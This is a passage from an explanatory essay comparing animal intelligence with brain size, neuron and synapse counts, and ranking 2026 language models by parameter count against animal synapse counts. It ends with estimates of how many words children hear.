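These experiments may show that flexible thought needs very few neurons. ZME Science (2017) quotes Lars Chittka, a co-author of the ball study, as saying it put the "final nail in the coffin" of the idea that small brains limit insects to simple learning. The experiments may instead show that the tasks never needed abstract thought, a reading Chittka has also supported in his work with Vasas. The two readings are compatible because both reject the assumption that clever behaviour requires a large brain, and each could be right about different tasks.

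For counting and matching, the second reading is more convincing. A model circuit shows only that a simple method could work, as Lind's simulation did for planning in ravens. But the bees' limitations are also consistent with simple methods. Bees forget the sample within seconds, while capuchin monkeys can match images regardless of the delay. Bees also struggle to match numbers above about four. *Interpreting insect behavior through the lens of executive functions* lists a study in which bumblebees learned a relational rule but, after long training, switched to repeating a choice that had been rewarded and changing one that hadn't.

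Vasas and Chittka's model also makes two testable predictions. A delay in the middle of a scan should make a bee underestimate the number of items, because its memory fades. Bees should also be unable to choose the middle of three numbers, since a single threshold can pick out only the largest or the smallest.

The ball experiment is a better case for the first reading, since neither circuit explains it. More recently, *Relational similarity in wild bumblebees* reported that wild bees matched items by their spatial relations across different alignments, with a flexibility that earlier studies hadn't found in great apes. But the experimenters couldn't control what the bees had already learned. And when a bee outperforms an ape on a reasoning test, it is more likely that the two animals solved it differently than that the bee reasons better.

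The second reading also matters for larger animals. If counting takes only a handful of neurons, then a crow's or monkey's ability to count doesn't show what its other billion neurons are for. Tests like these should carry little weight in deciding whether an animal or a machine is generally intelligent.

### Many skills, few kinds of problem

Researchers keep finding new abilities in bees. *Duration discrimination in the bumblebee Bombus terrestris*, for example, shows that bumblebees can tell long flashes of light from short ones, though such flashes don't matter to them in nature. But these experiments vary the stimuli much more than the kind of problem. In most of them, the bee chooses between stimuli and gets a reward immediately.

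Bees do worse when the form of a problem changes. No bee in the control colonies discovered how to open the two-step box, where the first action earned no reward. Honeybees have also failed a test of transitive inference. After researchers rewarded them for choosing A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, the bees didn't work out that they should prefer B to D. Apparently no one has given the same bees a broad set of tests, as Pika and colleagues did with ravens. The studies of concepts and zero used honeybees, while the ball and puzzle-box studies used bumblebees.

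A long list of skills can also come from a collection of separate circuits. If each skill took 500 neurons, the mushroom bodies would have room for 680 of them. Such an animal would seem very versatile, but it could not approach a problem that none of its circuits fitted. Real circuits share neurons, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why general intelligence requires more than a large number of abilities. Image classifiers are even more limited in this way. A contributor to the forum LessWrong, guicost, estimated that an image classifier could match bees' accuracy with about a thousand times less computation, but it could only classify images.

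A bee's failure to learn a task doesn't prove that a million neurons are too few for it, because the bee may not live long enough to learn it. Bridges and colleagues cite a study in which bumblebees foraged for an average of only eight days before they died, so two days of training took up a quarter of that time. Capuchins, rhesus monkeys and pigeons needed hundreds of trials to learn a more demanding version of the sameness task, and Cope and colleagues doubt that a bee would live long enough to finish the training.

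## Does intelligence rise with the number of neurons across species?

Among monkeys and apes, species with larger brains do better on some tests of learning and self-control. The pattern is much weaker between distantly related animals, partly because brain size is a poor guide to the number of neurons and partly because it is hard to test a whale and a monkey fairly. Humans have two to three times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, which may help explain why we reason better. But we also have language and learn from many generations of other people, and we can't separate these causes by studying living species.

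### An ordinary primate brain with more neurons

As the cortex gains neurons, its mass grows much faster in other mammals than in primates. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas based on counts from several dozen mammal species. Cortical mass grows in proportion to N^1.09 in primates and N^1.58 in other mammals, including rodents, where N is the number of cortical neurons. Ten times as many neurons therefore make a primate's cortex about 12 times heavier, but a rodent's or a hoofed animal's about 38 times heavier. In most mammals, neurons get larger and more thinly spread as the cortex grows, but much less so in primates.

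| Species | Brain mass (grams) | Cortical neurons (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,460 | 16.3 |
| Chimpanzee | 449 | 6–7 |
| African elephant | 4,420 | 5.6 |
| Minke whale | 2,684 | 3.2 |
| Baboon | 152 | 2.9 |
| Giraffe | 700 | 1.7 |
| Rhesus monkey | 93 | 1.7 |

A baboon has nearly as many cortical neurons as a minke whale, though the whale's brain is 18 times as heavy. A non-primate mammal would need a cortex of roughly 20 kilograms to have as many neurons as ours, if the formula relating cortex mass to neuron count in such mammals held at that size.

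In most respects, the human brain is what one would expect of a primate with so many neurons. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, a 2014 paper by Suzana Herculano-Houzel and two colleagues, reports that it has the expected mass and volumes of grey and white matter, and that its ratio of cerebellar to cortical neurons is similar to that of other mammals. The total number of neurons stands out, at about three times that of a gorilla or orangutan according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*.

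"Expected" is a fairly loose standard, though. A formula that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues use for primates predicts 24.5 billion cortical neurons for a brain of our mass, one and a half times the actual count. Even if the human brain has exactly the cells we would expect, its neurons could still connect in unusual ways. The cell counts make it plausible, but don't establish, that humans are clever because they have more neurons.

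### Elephants and whales

*The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human total. But 251 billion of them are in the cerebellum, and the cortex has slightly fewer neurons than a chimpanzee's. The same research group has suggested that the extra cerebellar neurons help control the trunk or support communication by very low-pitched sound. The elephant is an exception to the rule that intelligence rises with the number of neurons only if cerebellar neurons matter as much to reasoning as cortical ones do. They probably don't, since some people manage without a cerebellum.

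Whales are a harder case because researchers disagree about how many neurons they have. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, examined ten long-finned pilot whales. Using stereology, which samples cells in thin slices, they estimated an average of 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex, almost twice the human figure from the same method. Ridgway, Brownson and colleagues (2019), in *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums*, similarly conclude that killer whales have more cortical neurons than any other mammal.

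Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues think such figures are far too high. They used the isotropic fractionator on half of one minke whale's brain and got 3.2 billion neurons for the whole cortex, compared with the 12.8 billion an earlier stereological study had estimated for minke whales. Their formula for whales and hoofed mammals predicts only 3 billion for the short-finned pilot whale, a close relative of Mortensen's animals.

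They blame undersampling. The earlier minke study counted at most 215 neurons per brain, and Mortensen and colleagues counted an average of 198. But a small sample mainly makes an estimate noisy. If the sampling positions are random, a count of 200 has a random error of about 7%, and all ten pilot whales had estimates between 29 and 46 billion. An error large enough to turn 3 billion into 37 billion must have another cause, such as mistaking other cells for neurons or sampling the densest tissue too often.

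The lower count could be wrong too, because any neurons the fractionator's stain missed would have been counted as other cells. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues point out that their count of other cells agrees well with the earlier study's, but this is weak reassurance, because 9.6 billion missed neurons would have raised that count by only about 7%. The stain also found the expected number of neurons in the whale's cerebellum, which is more reassuring. Still, they examined only one whale, and an older direct count found 6,500 to 7,000 neurons per milligram of cortex in fin whales. At that density, the minke's grey matter would contain 7 to 8 billion neurons.

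The lower figures seem more likely to match those of other mammals, but the expected values come mostly from the same counting method, so the match isn't fully independent evidence.

We also know too little about what whales can do to use them as evidence against a link between neuron numbers and intelligence. Mortensen and colleagues take their result as evidence that neuron numbers don't explain human intelligence, but acknowledge that pilot whales' cognitive abilities are unknown. Captive bottlenose dolphins have followed new instructions with five elements, such as taking one particular hoop to one particular frisbee, but they are a different species and nobody has a reliable neuron count for them. We would need a neuron count and a measure of intelligence from the same species.

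A neuron may also contribute more to intelligence in some species than in others. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues cite evidence that a minke whale's cortical neurons have fewer branches than a giraffe's and fewer spines, the small bumps where many synapses form. The whale's neurons also seem to use some of their energy to produce heat, which may be useful in cold water but doesn't help with reasoning.

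### Brain size and self-control

In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues tested 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks. One was the transparent-tube task, on which ravens match chimpanzees. The other, A-not-B, resembled the moved-food task that New Caledonian crows at first failed. *The comparative science of "self-control"* reports that absolute brain volume best predicted success, while the size of a species' social groups predicted it poorly.

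The correlation comes almost entirely from the anthropoids, the group that includes monkeys, apes and humans. According to *Self-control has a social role in primates*, MacLean's analysis found a significant relationship in anthropoids (P below 0.01) but not in other mammals (P = 0.71). These calculations allowed for shared ancestry, because closely related species resemble each other and don't count as independent evidence. On the A-not-B task, only the anthropoids did better than guessing, though this comparison included just three species of bird.

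The result is consistent with the neuron explanation. In primates, neuron number rises almost in proportion to brain volume, so volume should predict ability if ability depends on neuron number. In other mammals, volume grows much faster than neuron number and should be a worse predictor. But anything else that grows with a primate's brain, such as the number of synapses, could also explain the anthropoid result.

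These tasks also require only modest self-control. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* distinguishes holding back a useless movement, which is all the tube task requires, from giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. The second is much more closely related to planning. Even a perfect correlation with performance on the tube task would be weak evidence about reasoning.

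### Does greater capacity explain human learning?

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) argue in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* that humans differ from other primates mainly in how much information their minds can store and how quickly they can pass it between systems such as memory and attention. They reject what they call "silver bullet" theories, which credit human intelligence to one special ability, such as grammar or understanding other minds. They think such abilities grow out of greater general capacity, which they attribute to more neurons, packed more densely.

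Their best evidence is that humans learn simple, arbitrary tasks much faster than other animals. In one task, an animal sees three wooden objects and finds food under the odd one out. Children aged three to five needed an average of 203 trials to reach 90% accuracy, while chimpanzees needed 2,208 and monkeys 3,508. Cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800 trials.

The order matches the number of cortical neurons in monkeys, chimpanzees and humans, but the sizes of the gaps don't. Chimpanzees have about four times as many cortical neurons as rhesus monkeys. If the monkeys in this experiment had about as many as rhesus monkeys, chimpanzees needed only about a third fewer trials despite having four times the neurons. Children have about two and a half times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees and needed less than a tenth as many trials.

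A threshold between chimpanzees and humans could produce this pattern. But children may also already understand what an odd one out is before they start the task, and Cantlon and Piantadosi accept that instruction explains part of the human advantage. Six-year-olds needed only 96 trials, less than half as many as the younger children. Since the number of neurons is set before birth, as Cantlon and Piantadosi say, this improvement must have come from experience and the maturing of existing neurons.

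They also show how a gradual increase in memory capacity could produce a new ability. Seeing that ABBA, CDDC and EFFE follow the same pattern requires holding four items in mind at once. They used a computer model that searches for short programs to describe sequences, such as "repeat 'abb' three times" for "abbabbabb". A program is useful only if it is shorter than the sequence, and programs for very short sequences generally aren't, so a learner with a small memory can do no better than memorise the sequences. The model began to find patterns once its memory could hold more than four or five items.

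This is a good demonstration that smooth growth in one quantity can produce a threshold in another, but it is less clear that this threshold lies between apes and humans. In one test of memory for sequences of locations, baboons reliably beat chance only with three or four items, while humans managed six. But after a year of practice, chimpanzees remembered the positions of five briefly shown numerals about as well as people did. With six, they got 65% right and people 80%. If patterns become detectable at about five items, chimpanzees seem to have enough memory to detect them. The exact number also depends on which operations Cantlon and Piantadosi gave the model for building its programs.

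### Culture

Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, argues that human intelligence comes largely from sharing information across communities and generations. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) describes his idea of a shared "cultural brain". On this view, comparing one human brain with one chimpanzee brain misses much of the difference, because the human has learned what millions of other people worked out.

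In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested a related idea, that humans have special skills for learning from others. They tested chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged about two and a half on the set of tasks that other researchers later adapted for ravens. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on physical problems but much better on social ones.

The children already had more than twice as many cortical neurons as the chimpanzees but no clear advantage on physical problems, which is hard to explain by neuron count alone. However, many of the apes were much older than the children, who may not have had time to benefit from their extra neurons. The social tasks may also have favoured the children because a human did the demonstrating or pointing.

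Even a small improvement in learning from others could have large effects over many generations. Suppose a group invents one useful technique per generation and passes on a fraction f of everything it knows. Its stock of techniques will settle at 1/(1 − f), which is two if f is 0.5, ten if f is 0.9, and a hundred if f is 0.99. A group whose members learn slightly more reliably could end up knowing ten times as much, even if they are no better at inventing things.

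Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that a learner needs enough capacity to absorb a culture. Apes don't reach the level of a human child even when people give them an unusual amount of attention and teaching. In an experiment with a puzzle box, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned one-stage and two-stage solutions from others, but only children aged three and four learned the three-stage solution. Their argument seems right, so brain capacity and culture are not really rival explanations. But the capacity needed to absorb an idea may be much smaller than the capacity needed to invent it, so we can't use the achievements of human societies to work out how large a single brain has to be.

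### A difference in kind

In 2008 Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued that human reasoning differs in kind from that of other animals. They accepted that many animals can notice that two things look alike, but claimed that only humans reason about relations between relations. Cantlon and Piantadosi give the example of recognising that a dog is to a doghouse as a bird is to a birdhouse. If this ability needs special mental machinery, a chimpanzee's brain could grow to any size and still lack it.

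Some animals pass simple tests of this kind. Crows, monkeys and apes, for example, have succeeded at versions of a task in which they see a pair of identical shapes and then have to choose another identical pair over a pair that doesn't match. But they may only be noticing that one pair looks more varied than the other, much as a bee may match images by their familiarity. Pepperberg (2020), in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, notes that critics have challenged claims of such reasoning in animals that haven't been trained to use symbols.

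Chimpanzees that have learned tokens for "same" and "different" solve problems about relations more easily than chimpanzees that haven't. Children under four often succeed only when they hear a word for the relation. Learning a symbol doesn't add neurons, so the ability to solve these problems depends at least partly on what an individual has learned. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli could still be right that something in the human brain lets us invent such symbols, since the chimpanzees got theirs from people.

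### Tests that suit one species

The psychologist Euan Macphail proposed in the 1980s that non-human vertebrates don't differ in intelligence. He argued that apparent differences come from "contextual variables", such as how well an animal can see the objects, how much it wants the reward or how easily it can make the required movement. He made an exception for humans because of language. If he was right, the enormous differences in neuron number among other vertebrates don't affect their intelligence.

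Tests with the problem he described are easy to find. *NSF Workshop Report* (Gogola, Joyce and colleagues, 2025) observes that ferrets don't use their paws for complex tasks such as tool use, so a test with tools could make them look less intelligent than they are. Pepperberg describes starlings that learned to tell rising tones from falling ones but mostly failed when the tones moved to a different key. Overall pitch may carry meaning for starlings, so ignoring it, as the test required, could be a mistake.

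Communication can help with this problem. Pepperberg taught a grey parrot named Alex to answer questions such as "What color bigger?" He could also answer when the objects were new, say which was smaller, and say "none" when the two were the same size. She thinks learning words probably didn't give him the concept but made it much easier for him to show that he had it. A grey parrot without this training might have done much worse on the same test, despite having essentially the same brain.

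Even so, Macphail's hypothesis is probably too strong. In a study of 79 primate species, researchers rewarded animals for choosing one object over another, then repeatedly switched which one brought the reward. Apes learned a general rule for dealing with a switch, whereas lemurs and their relatives had to learn each new pairing from the beginning. Poor eyesight or a lack of interest in the food probably doesn't explain the difference, because either would slow all learning, and lemurs learn some simple associations quickly and have trouble mainly with the reversals.

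Pepperberg has a good explanation for why species often get similar scores. Many share basic abilities to keep track of objects, quantities and space, so tests that require only these abilities will show few differences. This may be why macaques can nearly match great apes on a broad set of tasks despite having about a quarter as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees. More demanding tests require an animal to work out which of several rules applies.

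### The step from ape to human

A human brain weighs about three times as much as a chimpanzee's, which weighs about five times as much as a rhesus monkey's. Yet humans have writing, mathematics and spacecraft, while the difference in intelligence between chimpanzees and monkeys is hard to detect on some tests. These comparisons suggest but do not establish that intelligence rises sharply at some brain size between 400 and 1,500 grams.

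But this comparison uses a different measure of ability for each step. We compare monkeys with chimpanzees by testing individuals, and chimpanzees with humans by looking at what whole societies have built over thousands of years. Modern humans had no writing for most of their history, so a human-sized brain wasn't enough to produce it quickly. When Herrmann and colleagues gave toddlers and chimpanzees the same physical problems, the gap largely disappeared. The gap would surely be much larger with adults, but adults have also had years of language and teaching.

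It is no easier to show that intelligence rises smoothly with the number of neurons, because data from only two species can fit a straight line, a gentle curve or a sudden jump equally well. *Homo erectus* and other extinct human relatives had brains of intermediate size, but nobody can test their intelligence.

People with one working hemisphere provide a better test of whether the number of neurons is what matters. Half a normal human cortex has about 8 billion neurons, barely more than a chimpanzee's 6 or 7 billion. Nobody has counted these patients' neurons, but some of them score above average on verbal tests, including two who had strokes around birth. If human reasoning required a minimum number of cortical neurons between the chimpanzee's number and ours, that minimum would have to be close to the chimpanzee's. If reasoning rose smoothly with the number of neurons alone, these people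 should reason only slightly better than chimpanzees. Something besides the number of neurons must therefore account for much of the difference in reasoning between chimpanzees and humans, so the threefold step in brain size is not good evidence for either a threshold or smooth growth.

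## Where do artificial networks rank among animals by synapse count?

If one synapse counts as one parameter, the largest artificial networks of published size rank among the birds. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, has about as many parameters as an ostrich has synapses, and the human cortex has about forty times as many. Yet Kimi K3 can write software, which no ostrich can do, and it can't find its own food as an ostrich does. Some of the synapse counts behind this ranking are very rough, and even where the counts are good, the ranking is a poor guide to ability.

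### The bee as a unit of size

The beepower, a half-joking unit, equals one billion parameters because a honeybee has about a billion synapses in its mushroom bodies (140,000 neurons times 7,000 synapses each). GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, has 175 beepower, which puts it near a hedgehog or a quail. The human cortex has about 140,000 beepower.

The same multiplication can rank any animal whose neurons have been counted. The table uses neurons in the cortex for mammals and in the pallium for birds.

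| Animal | Neurons counted | Synapses at 7,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Honeybee (mushroom bodies) | 140,000 | 1 billion |
| Pigeon | under 200 million | under 1.4 trillion |
| Ostrich | 400 million | 2.8 trillion |
| Carrion crow | over 600 million | over 4 trillion |
| Raven | 1.2 billion | 8 trillion |
| Rhesus monkey | 1.7 billion | 12 trillion |
| Chimpanzee | 6–7 billion | 42–49 trillion |
| Human | 16.3 billion | 114 trillion |

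Both numbers used to define the bee as a unit are doubtful. A bee has about 340,000 neurons in its two mushroom bodies, so the count of 140,000 probably covers only one of them, and including the other would at least double the unit. The figure of 7,000 synapses per neuron is more doubtful still, because it comes from the human neocortex and there is no good reason to expect an insect's neuron to have as many synapses as ours. Eleni Shor, who posted a comparison of bees and image classifiers under the name guicost, used a published estimate of a billion synapses for the bee's whole brain, or about 1,000 per neuron.

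### Recounting with a fly

The best synapse counts for an insect come from the fruit fly. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) used electron microscope images to map the whole brain of one female fly, and found 139,255 neurons with 54.5 million synapses between them, or about 390 per neuron. Software detected about 130 million synapses in the whole brain, which would be about 930 per neuron, but fewer than half of those join two neurons on the map. An earlier map of part of the fly's brain had over 25,000 neurons and 20 million synapses, or about 800 per neuron, according to *Mapping the mind of a fly* (Pipkin, 2020).

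*Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* counts connected pairs of neurons in the 2024 map instead of synapses. Leaving out the weakest links, it reports 2.7 million connections, or 19 per neuron. Such a pair may be the closest match to a parameter, because two units in an artificial network share one connection with one adjustable strength, whereas one fly neuron can contact another through many separate synapses.

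Applying each ratio to the same 140,000 bee neurons gives very different units.

| What counts as a connection | Number per neuron | Size of one bee | GPT-3 in bees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses, using the human figure | 7,000 | 1 billion | 175 |
| All synapses detected in the fly | 930 | 130 million | 1,300 |
| Synapses between mapped fly neurons | 390 | 55 million | 3,200 |
| Connected pairs of fly neurons | 19 | 2.7 million | 65,000 |

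GPT-3 goes from a small swarm to an entire hive without gaining a parameter.

The fly's ratios may be too low for a bee. A bee's brain has roughly ten times as much volume per neuron as a fly's, so each neuron may have room for more synapses. Dorkenwald and colleagues measured 7.4 synapses per cubic micrometre (a cube with sides of a thousandth of a millimetre) in the parts of the fly's brain where neurons connect. If a bee's brain, with a volume of one cubic millimetre, were equally dense throughout, it would contain 7.4 billion synapses. That is certainly too high, since cell bodies take up some of the space, but it is seven times the figure that guicost used. Volume is no better as a general guide, because mammalian cortex has less than one synapse per cubic micrometre.

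The ranking is much more certain at the human end. The birds still lack synapse counts, so the estimate for the ostrich could easily change severalfold.

### The models of 2026

Most of the largest models are now mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Their place in the ranking therefore depends heavily on whether we count all their parameters or only those used for each token.

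| Model | Total parameters | Used for each token | Animal nearest the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 175 billion | Hedgehog |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 52 billion | Pigeon |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | Pigeon |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Ostrich |

The figures for Large 4 come from its developer, Mistral (2026), and those for Ergo from ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026). According to Reuters' *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals*, Moonshot claimed in July 2026 that its Kimi K3 was the largest model with publicly downloadable parameters. The number of parameters Kimi K3 uses for each token comes from 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese guide to how the model was trained.

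By the smaller number, all three newer models rank below GPT-3, and so below a hedgehog, which can't be right as a ranking of ability. According to Amazon's announcement, reproduced in eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo*, Ergo wrote a complete chess game with a computer opponent from a single instruction. Companies choose their best examples, but GPT-3 couldn't have come close to this. There is some outside evidence of Kimi K3's ability. Reuters reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found it comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, especially on complex tasks with many steps.

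The total parameter count is also the better match for a synapse count. A synapse that receives a spike every ten seconds still counts as a synapse, so a parameter that is unused for most tokens should still count as a parameter. The number of parameters used for each token should be used to compare computation.

### Guessing the size of closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading models. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tries to estimate them from how many obscure facts each model can recall. A model can't work out the year a minor museum opened, so it has to store that fact, which takes parameters.

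Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity, later discarding 89 as ambiguous, and tested 93 models of known size on them. Scores rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, so a closed model's score can be used to estimate its size. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which corresponds to 4.7 trillion parameters.

The line is so shallow that five extra percentage points in the score double the estimated size. The first version of the paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. It had subtracted marks for wrong answers but then rounded negative scores up to zero, which inflated the scores of small models because they guess more often. When two critics removed the rounding and 131 bad questions, they got about 1.5 trillion. Li has since dropped the penalty for wrong answers and now gives a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Counting each parameter as a synapse, that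 range runs from slightly more than a pigeon has to slightly more than a rhesus monkey has.

The method also underestimates the size of models that decline to answer, because it measures how many facts a model will produce on request. It puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about 890 billion parameters and its successor, Opus 4.8, at 236 billion, but Li attributes the drop to the newer model's tendency to decline questions. The estimates are therefore rough lower bounds. Only two of the 93 models used to fit the line were large enough to test it above a trillion parameters.

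### Facts take room and skills take less

Li's results on models of known size are more useful here than the guesses about closed ones. In mixture-of-experts models, knowledge depended more on the total number of parameters than on the number used for each token, although the second number varies less from model to model, which limits how well it can predict knowledge. Across 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, knowledge of obscure facts at a given size improved by about a tenth of a percentage point a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement.

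Reasoning and following instructions are a different matter. Li cites the "Densing Law", the claim that the ability a model gets from each parameter doubles every three and a half months. That rate would multiply it more than a thousandfold in three years, which seems far too much. In Li's own example, a 2026 model with 7 billion parameters matches a 2023 model with 70 billion on some standard tests. This is a much smaller gain, but it is still tenfold in three years, with no change in what a parameter is.

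No fixed conversion rate between parameters and synapses can hold while networks keep improving. If a network matches some animal at reasoning today, a network a tenth of the size may do so in three years, while the animal's synapse count stays the same. A network can also improve in much less time without changing size. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that three more weeks of training raised Large 4's scores in coding and cyber defence. Training doesn't change the number of parameters, so this improvement wouldn't affect the model's rank by synapse count.

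The ranking does reasonably predict that a network with the capacity of an ostrich's pallium can store a vast number of facts, as such networks do. An ostrich presumably uses its capacity for other things.

The ranking doesn't predict ability in general, because neither animals nor networks are consistently more capable at a similar size. GPT-3, with about as many parameters as a hedgehog has synapses, wrote passable essays. Dorkenwald and colleagues point out that a fly can see, smell, walk, fly, navigate over distances and form long-term memories. It does all this with 54.5 million mapped synapses. The smallest language model in Li's study has 135 million parameters, more than twice as many, and models of about that size struggle with all but the easiest questions. A network of 50 million parameters could perhaps run a fly's body with good training, but a language model of that size certainly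 lacks the abilities a fly needs.

### Matching a model to part of a brain

Language models don't have to see, run or keep a body warm, so it may be fairer to compare them with the part of a brain that does similar work. The two areas of the human cortex best known for language, Broca's and Wernicke's, take up about 6% of it, or roughly a billion neurons. At 1,000 synapses per neuron, they would have about a trillion synapses. PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, has 540 billion parameters, a little over half that number. At the time, this could be taken as evidence that a parameter and a synapse are roughly equivalent.

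But at 7,000 synapses per neuron, a more realistic figure for the cortex, the two areas have about 7 trillion synapses, or two and a half times Kimi K3's parameter count. The areas are also an imperfect match for what a language model does. Broca's area helps to control speech, which a text model doesn't do, while a language model also writes programs, solves equations and recalls facts, for which people use much of the remaining 94%.

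Hearing gives many more synapses per parameter than language does. The auditory cortex is about 7% of the cortex, so it should have between one and eight trillion synapses. Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022, transcribes speech nearly as accurately as a person does, with fewer than two billion parameters. The auditory cortex therefore has at least 500 synapses for every Whisper parameter, compared with between 0.4 and 2.4 synapses per parameter for language, using Kimi K3.

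The brain may use synapses wastefully for hearing, or the auditory cortex may do much more than Whisper. For example, it recognises a friend's voice and works out where a noise came from, which Whisper doesn't do. I know of no way to estimate how many synapses those abilities should take, and without that estimate the ratio of 500 mostly reflects how narrow Whisper's task is.

### A bee and an image classifier on the same task

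guicost avoided this problem by looking for a task that both a bee and a network had done. In a 2004 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, bees flew into a maze past a sample picture and then chose among four pictures at the far end, one of which led to sugar solution. The pictures showed star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems and landscapes. The bees trained for three days, with about 80 rewards each, to choose the picture identical to the sample.

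The bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and did equally well with new pictures. They also scored about 60% when the right answer was a different picture of the same kind of thing, which nobody had trained them to choose. Their eyesight may have limited their scores, since guicost estimates that each picture reached the bee's eye at a resolution of only about 20 by 20 pixels.

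The network was a ResNet-12, a small convolutional network. After one example of each of five categories, it sorted 32-by-32-pixel pictures into them with 72.8% accuracy. Five choices are harder than four, and guicost calculates that the bees would have scored about 55% with five. But the bees' two kinds of flower looked very similar, so the network's pictures may have been easier to tell apart.

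The network needs about 2 × 10^7 FLOP to classify a picture. For the bee, guicost borrowed Carlsmith's method for the human brain:

1. A billion synapses, each receiving 0.3 spikes per second at 10 FLOP per spike, need 3 × 10^9 FLOP/s.
2. A million neurons, each using 10^4 FLOP/s to determine when to fire, need 10^10 FLOP/s.
3. The mushroom bodies contain about a third of the neurons, so their share of the total is about 4 × 10^9 FLOP/s.
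4. A choice that takes five seconds therefore uses 2 × 10^10 FLOP.

On these figures, the bee uses 1,000 times as much computation as the network. But the five seconds per choice is a guess. Zhang and colleagues reported about two visits per bee in ten minutes. With ten bees, that allows 30 seconds per visit, which guicost shortened "somewhat arbitrarily" to the time a bee might spend on the choice itself. Other steps in the estimate are just as easy to change.

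| Change to the calculation | Bee's computation compared with the network's |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 times |
| The choice takes one second | 200 times |
| Determining when to fire takes 100 FLOP/s per neuron, Carlsmith's low figure | 260 times |
| The network has to process the sample and all four choices, as the bee does | 200 times |
| The task occupies a tenth of the mushroom bodies | 100 times |

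Together, all four changes make the bee and the network equal. Using Carlsmith's high figure for the second step, 10^6 FLOP/s per neuron, would instead raise the original factor above 80,000. The animal ranking is based entirely on the number of synapses, which accounts for less than a quarter of the bee's total.

The last row of the table matters most, because a bee's mushroom bodies do much besides recognising images. guicost acknowledges that this is probably the comparison's largest bias against bees, but didn't know how to correct for it. The tenth is Carlsmith's upper guess for the share of the human visual cortex that works on recognising images, and his lower guess is 0.3%.

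The AI researcher Rohin Shah added two more objections. Bees could probably cope with very different pictures, such as stylised ones, on which the network would fail. A bee may also recognise the right picture but choose to fly elsewhere, so a bee that scores 60% might know the answer 90% of the time. He would reduce the factor about 50-fold, to 20.

Shah's factor of 20 is a rough guess at the gap between the human brain and a machine capable enough to transform the economy. He expected this gap to be much smaller than the one between a bee and a classifier, because such a machine would need a fairly broad understanding of the world. If the human brain performs between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s, the machine would need 10^10 to 10^14 FLOP/s with a factor of 1,000, or 5 × 10^11 to 5 × 10^15 with a factor of 20. The choice of factor changes the estimate 50-fold, which is less than the 10,000-fold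 uncertainty about the brain.

All of these figures also leave out the resources used in learning to make the choice. The network learned from a large collection of labelled pictures before testing. The bees had four training pictures and about 80 rewards, plus whatever evolution had already built into their brains.

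## How many words does a child hear, and what can a model learn from as many?

By the age of 13, a typical child has heard very roughly 100 million words. Large language models train on one to ten trillion, at least 10,000 times as many. Models trained on only as many words as a child hears learn a good deal of grammar, though apparently less than a five-year-old knows, and the smallest of them learn almost nothing about the world. So 100 million words are enough for a child to learn a language, but today's training methods need far more.

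### Where the hundred million comes from

Estimates of how many words a child hears start from recordings of families at home. Betty Hart and Todd Risley published the best-known set in 1995. *A Naturalistic Home Observational Approach to Preschoolers' Language, Cognition, and Behavior* describes recording 42 families for an hour a month over 28 months, starting when the child was nine months old. The parents chose the time, and they may have talked more than usual with a researcher in the room. Short recordings do seem to overstate how much speech children hear, since hour-long videos of 44 infants contained two to four times as many nouns per minute as day-long audio recordings.

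Gilkerson and colleagues largely avoided this problem in a 2017 study of about 330 families around Denver. Children aged 2 to 48 months wore a small recorder all day, and software estimated how many words adults spoke nearby. The estimate includes overheard speech but not television. The assumption that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year comes from this study. According to *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023), that assumption inspired the size of the datasets in BabyLM, a yearly competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text.

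At those rates, a child would hear 26 to 91 million words in 13 years. BabyLM's larger dataset has 100 million words, which *ChapGTP, ILLC's Attempt at Raising a BabyLM* (2023) compares to what children typically receive until the age of 13. Neither set of recordings continues past the age of four, so the figures for the other nine years are extrapolated.

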